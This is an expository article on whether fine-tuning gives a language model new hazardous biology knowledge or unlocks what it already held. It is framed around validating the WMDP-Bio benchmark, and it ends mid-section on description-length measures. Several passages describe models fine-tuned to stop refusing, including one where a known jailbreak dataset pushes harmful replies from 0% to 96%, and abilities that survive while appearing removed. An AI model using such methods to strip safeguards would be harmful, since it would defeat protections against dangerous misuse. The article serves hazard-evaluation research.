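# Does fine-tuning give a language model new hazard knowledge, or unlock what it already knew?

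## Hazard benchmarks and the use of modified models to check them

A hazard benchmark is a set of questions or tasks meant to measure how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by explaining how to make a biological weapon. Developers and governments consider the scores when deciding how closely to guard a model. Researchers first need to check the benchmark itself, and one way is to test whether models they already believe to be more dangerous score higher on it. Many of these models come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

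The check therefore depends on what fine-tuning does. Extra training on biology might teach a model hazardous facts it didn't know, and a sound benchmark should then give it a higher score. But the training might only make the model more willing to answer or better at quizzes, which would also raise its score.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage in making one, runs the program over very large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists web pages, computer code, mathematics, images, audio and paywalled content among the pretraining material for GPT-4o. Predicting text well requires knowledge, because a model cannot reliably complete a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol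 without having learned something close to that fact. A model probably acquires most of what it knows about subjects such as virology during pretraining.

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data. A developer can train the model to imitate good answers, or let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, which is called reinforcement learning. Developers use both methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and may then fine-tune the assistant again for law, medicine or biology. When a company publishes a model's parameters (an "open-weight" release), outsiders with enough computing power can fine-tune it too, including people the company would not want to have access.

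Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional method, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright. They think this method works poorly for biology, because many biological questions have a safe general answer and a risky detailed one. A model that refuses to give the details, or to answer at all, may still hold the information. Unlearning, by contrast, is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

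### WMDP-Bio

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the running example used here, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It is a public test of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI brought together the academics and consultants who wrote it. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

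The writers began with a threat model, which sets out the steps an attacker would have to take: choosing an agent, designing, building and testing it, then repeating the process. They then wrote questions about the knowledge those steps require. The topics include the history of bioweapons programmes, methods for reconstructing viruses, and the engineered viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

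These questions stand in for more dangerous ones, which would help an attacker if published with their answers. Li and colleagues instead looked for knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. Two further experts screened each biology question for sensitive content. The benchmark therefore measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, on the assumption that a model that knows the related material well is likely to know the hazardous material well too.

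Its makers also wanted it to test whether an unlearning method had removed a field of knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. Ho and Berg suspect that this is why many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work.

Each prompt introduces multiple-choice questions about biology, gives one question with options lettered A to D, and ends with the word "Answer". Software then checks how likely the model is to produce each of the four letters next and takes the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write a reply. The score is the percentage of correct choices. The chance level is 25%, or about 318 of the 1,273 questions, provided that nothing in the options gives the answer away.

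According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg likewise consider poor results on biology benchmarks in general reassuring and good results highly ambiguous.

### Known-groups validation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the construct validity of an AI benchmark as the degree to which its scores support claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The direct way to establish this for a hazard benchmark would be to let people attempt an attack with the help of different models and see whether the high-scoring models got them further.

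Nobody can responsibly run that study. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that propose mutations, notes that laboratory validation would settle the matter but would mean recreating the biological threat. The benchmark instead compares the proposed mutations with existing laboratory measurements, which works for mutations but not for quiz answers. Written tasks are safer but provide weaker evidence. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on them may not predict performance in a laboratory.

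Comparing a benchmark with another test does not help much either. Li and colleagues compared WMDP-Bio with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, but both sets use the same format, so any weakness of the format would affect both. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any AI benchmarks have gone through this kind of validation, so a new one can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid.

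Psychologists had met this problem long before, since no one can directly observe a person's anxiety to check an anxiety test against it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out methods for cases where no adequate outside standard exists. The first is "group differences". If an understanding of the trait leads researchers to expect two groups to differ, they can give both groups the test and compare the scores. Cronbach and Meehl took their example from earlier work by Thurstone and Chave, who had tried out a scale of attitudes toward the church on church members and on people who did not attend. Attendance is not the same as attitude, but if the scale had found no difference between the two groups, its validity would have been in serious doubt.

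Researchers now call the method known-groups validation. The known-high group is the one they expect to score high for reasons independent of the test. On a written test of road knowledge, for example, taxi drivers should outscore adults who have never driven, because they have licences and years of driving experience. The two groups will overlap, since some non-drivers know the rules well and some drivers have forgotten them. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between group and score, and would have distrusted a very close one.

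Researchers can also predict that two groups will not differ. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* examined a Swedish instrument for judging how much nursing care patients need. The study predicted higher scores for some hospital wards than for others, but equal scores for basic care in two stroke units with similar patients. A comparable prediction for WMDP-Bio would be that fine-tuning a model on legal contracts does not change its score.

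Two warnings in Cronbach and Meehl apply directly to AI models. The first is that the standard used to judge a test is sometimes no better than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating over a test score. The second is that a test whose scores rise with coaching is a poor measure of ability if the coaching makes pupils better only at taking tests, but not if it makes them better at their schoolwork. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is much like comparing a pupil before and after coaching.

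### Experts, helpful-only models and domain-fine-tuned models

Human experts are the most independent known-high group, because their training and publications exist whether or not anyone has written a benchmark. Testers assume that a virologist, for example, has more knowledge of the field and more practical skill than a novice. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, use experts' scores to judge whether a model has reached expert level on a given test. But people and models are very different test subjects. Written questions can't measure the manual part of an expert's skill, and a benchmark that ranks people correctly could still rank models badly.

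A helpful-only model is a version of a model trained to answer without refusing. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by adding a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. In an earlier study, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, ordinary GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Testers assume that a helpful-only model is more willing to answer. This makes it more dangerous because a user gets more out of it, but the training is not designed to teach it biology. It is therefore not obvious that a helpful-only model belongs in the known-high group for a test of knowledge such as WMDP-Bio.

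Domain-fine-tuned models have had further training on material from one field, and testers assume that they know more about that field. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a recent example, a version of the general model GPT-5.5 that the company trained further for work in biology and drug research. It receives the same safety training as GPT-5.5, so a specialist model is not necessarily less likely to refuse.

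A model trained on biology papers plausibly knows more biology as a result, but this assumption is weaker than it looks. The developer knows which papers the model was trained on, but doesn't know how much of them it retained. The usual evidence that the training worked is a higher score on a biology test, which is circular if the goal is to find out whether such tests measure knowledge.

### Four causes of a higher score

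At least four different changes could explain why a model scores higher after fine-tuning, and harmless questions are enough to show them.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's benchmark score by making it refuse less often, without teaching it anything new. For example, a cautious model might decline to answer "Which foods most often carry salmonella?" because the question names a dangerous bacterium. After fine-tuning, it answers "poultry and eggs", which it already knew. How much fewer refusals matter depends on the scoring. If the model has to write out its answer, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. WMDP-Bio's usual method takes whichever of four letters the model rates most probable, regardless of what it would have written. An outright refusal is therefore impossible, although safety training might still shift the probabilities.

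Fine-tuning may raise a model's score by making it familiar with the test format, which is the way questions are asked and answered. A model may complete "The planet closest to the Sun is" with "Mercury" but get the multiple-choice question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" wrong when Mercury is option B, because it tends to choose A whatever the question. Practice on multiple-choice questions about any subject, even football, could correct this tendency without changing what the model knows about astronomy.

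Latent knowledge is information that a model stores but does not show under ordinary questioning. For example, a model might name the wrong city when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, however the question is formatted, but correctly fill in "Ouagadougou" when continuing a travel article. Suppose that after fine-tuning on the geography of other countries, with no mention of Burkina Faso, the model answers the direct question correctly. The fine-tuning cannot have supplied the fact, so it must have made the stored fact easier to reach.

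Fine-tuning can give a model new knowledge. For example, an older model's pretraining data doesn't include the winner of last Saturday's village chess tournament. If the model can name the winner after fine-tuning on a report of the tournament, it learned this from the fine-tuning data.

Researchers say that training elicits an ability the model already has and teaches one it lacked. For hazardous knowledge, only the chess case is teaching. The distinction can blur in practice, since a model may have half-learned a fact in pretraining and need only a little more exposure to use it reliably.

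Some invented numbers show why the final score does not reveal the cause. Let *k* be the share of questions on which the model can put a relevant fact to use, and suppose that it guesses at random on the rest. Let *r* be the share of questions it refuses, spread evenly over the test and marked wrong. Then:

score = (1 − *r*) × [*k* + (1 − *k*)/4]

A model with *k* = 40% and no refusals scores 55%. If fine-tuning raises *k* to 60%, the score rises to 70%. The model could have learned new facts that answer a fifth of the questions. It could also have held the facts for 60% of the questions from the start but failed to use a third of them, because the lettered options interfered or because ordinary questioning did not elicit them. In a test with written answers, the same rise from 55% to 70% could occur with *k* at 60% throughout, if the model at first refused about 21% of the questions and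 then stopped refusing.

Real training runs combine several causes of improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using a mix of refusal-removal data, multiple-choice science questions, exercises in spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and practice at browsing the web. They attribute the model's improvement partly to removing refusals and partly to greater biological ability. They also tested a version with only the refusals removed, so a reader can roughly subtract the effect of that change. The comparison does not separate the effects of format practice, latent knowledge and new facts. The training mix included the WMDP biology questions, so WMDP-Bio was no longer a fair test of that model, and they did not use it as one.

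## The claim that fine-tuning teaches only style and format

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view of fine-tuning, new knowledge is the least likely explanation for a higher score. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hypothesis, proposing that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning fine-tuning a model into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with people. A pretrained model has been trained on exam papers, forum threads and adverts, and can continue any of them. If a user types a question, it may reply with four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning on helpful answers makes it answer instead.

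The hypothesis makes one claim about where a model's knowledge comes from and another about how much data it takes to shape the model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues present the second as a corollary of the first, reasoning that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. But either claim could be true without the other. A model might need 100,000 examples to make good use of what it knows, even if it learned all of it in pretraining. Or a thousand examples might produce a good assistant, while training it on a million pages of virology would still teach it virology. The source of the knowledge matters most for a hazard benchmark, but LIMA mainly tested the amount of data.

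### What LIMA tested

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the same helpful style.

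Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%, using the April 2023 versions of those three models. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment, training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

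These results were striking in 2023, and they still support the claim that a small amount of data can do much to shape chat behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about specialist facts. The published examples include advice for the parent of a bored six-year-old and a recipe for shakshuka. The crowd workers chose the answer they preferred without an answer key, so they could easily have picked a fluent but wrong account of a viral protein. The experiment also could not show whether fine-tuning had taught the model new facts, because Zhou and colleagues picked their examples to demonstrate a style, did not set out to include facts the model lacked, and did not test whether it had retained any.

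Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy in 0.24%. On factual questions that take two steps to answer, GPT-4o preferred the copy specialised for that task, so preference is not always misleading, but it is a poor substitute for marking the answers.

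### Reasoning improves after style has settled

Raghavendra and colleagues then tested whether a small number of examples is enough when answers can be marked right or wrong. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, ranging from about 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, coding, instruction following and two-step factual questions. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Each additional example improves accuracy by less, but accuracy keeps rising beyond 100 and even 1,000 examples.

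The researchers then looked at what the remaining mistakes were. They collected the wrong answers given by Llama-3 8B before fine-tuning and after 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set, and had GPT-4o label each one for errors of format and of reasoning. Format errors had largely levelled off by 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest. Reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors with an *r*² of 0.98 in maths and 0.99 on the two-step questions, against 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors. (An *r*² of 1 means that one quantity follows the other perfectly along a straight line.)

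The different shapes of the two curves are better evidence than the correlations. Each correlation appears to use data from four versions of one model. The two counts would also almost certainly rise and fall together, because a wrong answer to a maths problem nearly always contains a reasoning error.

Defenders of the hypothesis have replied that it never required performance to peak early. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute the dispute to the lack of definitions for "knowledge" and "capabilities". They restate the hypothesis formally in terms of how little information a pretrained model needs to reach a chosen score. Raghavendra and colleagues had also strengthened the original claim, changing "almost entirely" learned in pretraining to "entirely".

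A defender of the hypothesis can also argue that fine-tuning only improves how a model uses knowledge it already has. This is plausible for school maths, since the web text used in pretraining contains all the arithmetic a model needs. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. But if every improvement counts as better use of existing knowledge, no result could contradict the hypothesis, so a fair test needs facts that are unlikely to be in the pretraining data.

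### A test with recent news

The same study ran something close to that test. It collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama-3 8B ends. Each event had a direct question (which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a two-step question (who is that artist's father?). The study tested the base model and a copy fine-tuned to reason in steps, supplying the events in different ways. The fine-tuning examples contained no information from after the cutoff. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100.

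| How the model got the events | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Reasoning-trained, direct | Reasoning-trained, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the events as plain text | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Training on direct questions with answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event placed in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The first and last rows favour the defenders. In the first, reasoning training quadrupled the score on direct questions without supplying any events, so the model must have been guessing better or drawing on stray knowledge it already held. In the last, the base model answered only 49 direct questions correctly with the relevant event in its prompt, while the reasoning-trained copy answered 86. The base model therefore often failed to use information it had.

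The results of training on questions and answers are evidence against the claim. This training raised the base model's score on direct questions from 8 to 65. The model knew little about these events beforehand, so better use of old knowledge can't explain most of the rise. Some of it is rote learning, since the test repeated the training questions word for word. But the base model's score also rose from 12 to 37 on two-step questions, which did not appear in that training. Part of this could be practice with the answer format. The rest means that fine-tuning taught the model some facts that it could use to answer new questions.

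Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that reasoning training helps a model learn new facts, but their figures support this only weakly. Training on the questions and answers added 57 points on direct questions for the base model and 49 for the reasoning-trained copy, which ended higher because it had started higher. On two-step questions the gains were 25 and 28 points, and with 100 questions a three-point difference means little. The reasoning-trained copy does look somewhat better if the gain is measured as a share of the questions each model had been getting wrong (72% against 62% on direct questions). It had a much clearer advantage when the event was in the prompt, but that is an advantage in using facts rather than learning them.

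The defenders are right about much of the improvement in reasoning, but fine-tuning can also teach new capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the distinction depends on whether training makes existing behaviour more reliable or extends what the model can do, not on the name of the training method. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that the answer depends on the starting model, particularly whether it already has the component skills for a task and produces some complete solutions.

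New skills seem especially hard to add after pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) describes an earlier controlled experiment on a model whose pretraining contained only error-free maths solutions. Fine-tuning did not teach the model to correct errors unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. However, correcting errors is a general skill, and learning a single fact about a virus is a much smaller task.

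### Extracting the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a final matrix *W* turns the output of the last layer, *f*(*x*), into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues took an unaligned base model, froze all its layers and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

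scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) · *f*(*x*)

The researchers trained a correction, Δ*W*, to imitate the next-token probabilities of the aligned version of the same model. Because the base model's layers, *f*, never change, the correction can change how the model words its answer but not how those layers process the question. They called whatever the correction could reproduce "superficial knowledge".

In these tests, the correction reproduced the full safety gain from alignment but only part of the gain in maths and truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 base model gave maximally harmful replies to 66% of a set of dangerous requests. With the correction it gave none, the same as the aligned model, and its toxic output also fell to zero. On school maths, the correction raised accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, while the aligned model reached 23.0%. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it recovered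 58% of the gain from alignment in maths and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives true and informative answers.

The proportions vary between model families. Going by the paper's figures, the correction recovered about a quarter of Mistral-7B's maths gain and about three quarters of its TruthfulQA gain.

Chen and colleagues describe the tasks where a gap remained as knowledge-intensive and conclude that alignment is not wholly superficial. But the gap does not show that alignment added facts. In their worked example, the corrected base model follows the same steps as the aligned model to work out a bill but makes an arithmetic error, adding $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the definition because they see no reason to count a change as superficial only when a single linear layer can make it. Neither test measures the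 specialist knowledge that WMDP-Bio covers.

The study is more informative about refusal. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned LLaMA2 7B on a dataset already known to break safety training. The model became far more willing to help with dangerous requests, with the share of maximally harmful replies rising from 0% to 96%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 46.5% to 46.6%. So if a helpful-only model scores no higher than its parent on WMDP-Bio, that result may not be evidence against the benchmark.

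### What changes inside the model

If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities, researchers should still be able to find the old abilities afterwards. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such abilities in small models with artificial tasks, where they controlled everything the model had learned.

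In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*'s, so a model could answer every string correctly by still counting *a*'s and adding one. They found signs of this kind of shortcut, a small addition on top of an intact ability, which they called a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small adjustments at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the counting of *a*'s and damaged the counting of *b*'s. A simple classifier could also read the number of *a*'s from the model's intermediate layers, although the model no longer output it.

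They then fine-tuned the model to count *a*'s again. It relearned this in roughly 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of *b*'s, and in about 3,000 when pretraining had included very few. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b*'s needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*'s. The faster relearning suggests that the first round of fine-tuning had not removed the original ability.

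They tested the same idea on models that write simple children's stories. They trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One model included a twist in 12% of its stories at the start of retraining and in 56% after 30 steps. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also began at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps the two were close, at 75% and 81%, so only early measurements show the difference.

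These experiments are good evidence that a model can keep an ability while appearing to have lost it. They are less informative about hazardous facts, because Jain and colleagues explicitly assume that a large pretrained model is unlikely to lack every ability relevant to the new task. That assumption is in doubt for rare facts about pathogens. Their results also include an exception, in which a model that had seen almost no examples of counting *b*'s in pretraining could still learn to do it properly when the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut did not always work.

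Evidence from larger models is less clear. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, a similarity index for the two versions stayed above 0.98 (out of 1) through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. Fine-tuning OLMo2 models on a further task also changed the weights most near the output. Both results are roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning only altered the wording of answers.

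But the layers that change most are not necessarily the most important. Zhao and colleagues next fine-tuned one part of the model at a time. On school maths, training a single intermediate fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% when they spread a similar number of trainable parameters over all the layers. Training only the top fifth of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all its layers. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that changing the final matrix was enough for refusals but left a gap in maths performance.

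Zhao and colleagues suggest that new knowledge is stored in the middle layers. But when they swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions of one model, its MMLU accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Changes this small can hardly show where knowledge is stored, and they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that ordinary instruction tuning adds very little of it.

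### What this means for training on hazard texts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on papers about dangerous pathogens and its WMDP-Bio score rises. If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for this kind of training, the papers mainly made existing knowledge easier to reach. In that case, the score should rise mostly early in training and then level off, and harmless biology papers in the same format should produce much of the same gain. The score should also rise about as much on held-out facts, which the papers neither state nor imply, as on facts the papers state. If the papers instead taught the model something new, the gain should be concentrated on the facts they state, for example twenty points on those facts and none on the held-out ones.

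The hypothesis also affects how to interpret a score that doesn't change after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on papers adds almost no knowledge, the fine-tuned model doesn't belong in the known-high group for a knowledge test, and a sound benchmark could give it the same score as its parent model.

The hypothesis may not extend this far. LIMA's 1,000 examples came mostly from popular websites, and a model trained on much of the web probably knew most of their content already. A technical corpus can be thousands of times larger and can contain facts that were rare or absent in pretraining. Models tend to learn unfamiliar facts slowly, so a short run may end before the model learns them. The wrapper results came from fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, and Jain and colleagues saw larger internal changes when they raised the rate.

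Long training on a corpus is called continued pretraining because the model goes on predicting ordinary text instead of imitating example answers. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that an extra phase of this training on domain texts consistently improved results on later tasks. *StatLLaMA* (2026), on specialist models for statistics, describes continued pretraining as building a foundation of knowledge and fine-tuning as governing how well a model applies it. That division is a useful rule of thumb, but better results on later tasks don't by themselves show that a model learned new facts.

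However, the news experiment also shows that a model may train on text that states a fact and still be unable to produce that fact when tested. Three passes over the events as plain text raised the base model's score on direct questions from 8 to 35, compared with 65 after training on questions and answers. Its score on two-step questions rose only from 12 to 16. A hundred short news items are a tiny corpus, and a longer run with the same facts in many wordings might do better.

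## Formal measures of eliciting versus teaching

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because almost any improvement can be explained as better use of old knowledge. Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much information fine-tuning supplies, in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, and two bits are enough to choose among four. If a few thousand bits enable a model to answer an unlimited number of new questions, those bits can't contain the answers, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

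### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in these terms. They describe a task *T* as a collection of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is then:

*C*(*T*, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T*

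For school maths at 90% accuracy this length is presumably very large, because the program has to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The researchers write *C*(*T*, δ | θ) for the same length when the program can also use a pretrained model's parameters, θ, free of charge. The difference is the information the model contains about the task:

*I*(*T*, δ; θ) = *C*(*T*, δ) − *C*(*T*, δ | θ)

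The hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for a short program, so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so the measurements are upper limits, taken from programs the researchers built. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt. Others contain a small set of training data and fine-tune the model on it before answering. A third kind contains the parameters of an adapter, a small trained add-on to the model. The researchers compressed the prompts and training data with the model itself, so a sentence to which the model gives a high probability adds very little length.

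Short programs raised scores substantially. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Instruction following needed longer programs, and the best scores required a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

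Starting from pretrained parameters, the researchers got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 67.6% on GSM8K, but when they started from random parameters, they could not get it above 1.1% with a program of any size they tried.

Complexity depends on the target score, so the last few points can add far more to the program's length than the first fifty. This fits the slow, continuing gains that Raghavendra and colleagues saw. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 reached 78.4% with a program the size of one small photograph, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. Chen and colleagues' method of changing only the final matrix produced neither short programs nor high scores. A short program of another kind might therefore still elicit the part of a gain that their correction missed.

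Some of the larger figures are probably far too high. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. That program probably replaces most of the model's parameters, and a much shorter one may exist. Versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 that their developers had already fine-tuned gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. But that fine-tuning had included training data for both tasks, so short programs may have been enough partly because the models had already been taught the tasks.

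Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying *I* to unsafe tasks. If a model contains little information about such a task, releasing its parameters doesn't make the task much easier. Nobody can currently calculate *I*, because that requires finding the shortest program that does the task without any model.

A short program can do well on a fixed multiple-choice test by storing the answers. The answer key to WMDP-Bio takes only 2,546 bits, or 2 bits for each of its 1,273 questions, and a program that also had to recognise each question could probably fit within a kilobyte. A short program that does well on those exact questions therefore does not prove that the model already had the knowledge. The maths result is convincing because the program was trained on different problems from the ones in the test.

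### Deriving excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the information a model takes in during training, instead of the length of a finished program. Calculating this measure, called excess description length (EDL), requires only the training record and a test set.

The first step treats a model's error as a length. Each training example consists of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, called the label. If the model gives the label a probability *p*, its loss on that example is

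ℓ = −log₂ *p*

A label to which the model gives a probability of 25% counts as 2 bits, one with 50% counts as 1 bit, and one with 100% counts as 0 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that this is also the average number of bits needed to send the label to someone who has the model's predictions and uses the best code for them.

The second step adds up these costs over a training run. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has all the inputs and labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Both hold identical copies of the untrained model. Alice sends the first label, coded with the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She then sends the next label, coded with the updated model, and so on. With θ₀ for the starting parameters and θᵢ for the parameters after example *i*, her total cost is the description length:

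MDL = ℓ(θ₀; *x*₁, *y*₁) + ℓ(θ₁; *x*₂, *y*₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

Each label is scored before the model trains on it, so memorising a label can't reduce the number of bits needed to send it. Bob ends up with Alice's trained model although she never sends him any parameters. They may train on the data again to improve the model, but Bob already has the labels, so later passes don't add to the total number of bits sent.

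The third step removes the part of the cost that training did not eliminate. Let *L* be the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Coding *n* such examples would still take *n* × *L* bits. Subtracting this gives:

EDL = MDL − *n* × *L* = sum over all examples of (loss before the update − *L*)

On a graph of loss against examples seen, EDL is the area between the first-pass training curve and the model's final loss.

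A hypothetical example shows what this adds to a final score. Two models train on 100 four-option questions. Both start at a loss of 2 bits per label, equivalent to guessing evenly among the options, and finish at 0.5 bits, or about a 71% probability on the right answer. Model A stays at 2 bits for five examples, then drops immediately to 0.5. Model B improves steadily over all 100 examples.

| | Model A | Model B |
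|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending the labels (MDL) | 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5 = 57.5 bits | 100 × 1.25 = about 125 bits |
| Cost with the finished model | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits |
| EDL | 7.5 bits | about 75 bits |

The two models would score the same on a benchmark after training. But the difference between them suggests that A already had the ability and needed only a hint to use it, while B had to learn it from the data.

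Donoway and colleagues explain the sudden drop with the question "What is 2 + 2?". A model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are reasonable continuations. One example shows which kind of reply the task requires, and the model can then use that kind for every other sum. If the model gave eight kinds of reply equal probability, the example removes three bits of uncertainty about which kind is right, even when the label itself took only one or two bits to send.

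When the labels are random, EDL is about zero. A model may memorise them all, but it can only guess each label before training on it, and memorising them doesn't help with new examples. EDL can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new examples.

### What EDL does with separate facts

Arithmetic follows a rule, whereas much of what WMDP-Bio tests consists of separate facts. Donoway and colleagues model that kind of learning on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of coupons. Here, a task contains *K* facts, and each training example presents one at random. The model learns a fact the first time it appears, which lowers the loss on later questions about it by Δ bits. After *n* examples,

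EDL ≈ *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) × e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 1,000 facts and the same fall from 2 bits to 0.5 as before, Δ is 1.5 and the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) | Final test loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.07 | 1.86 |
| 1,790 | 801 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1,499 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

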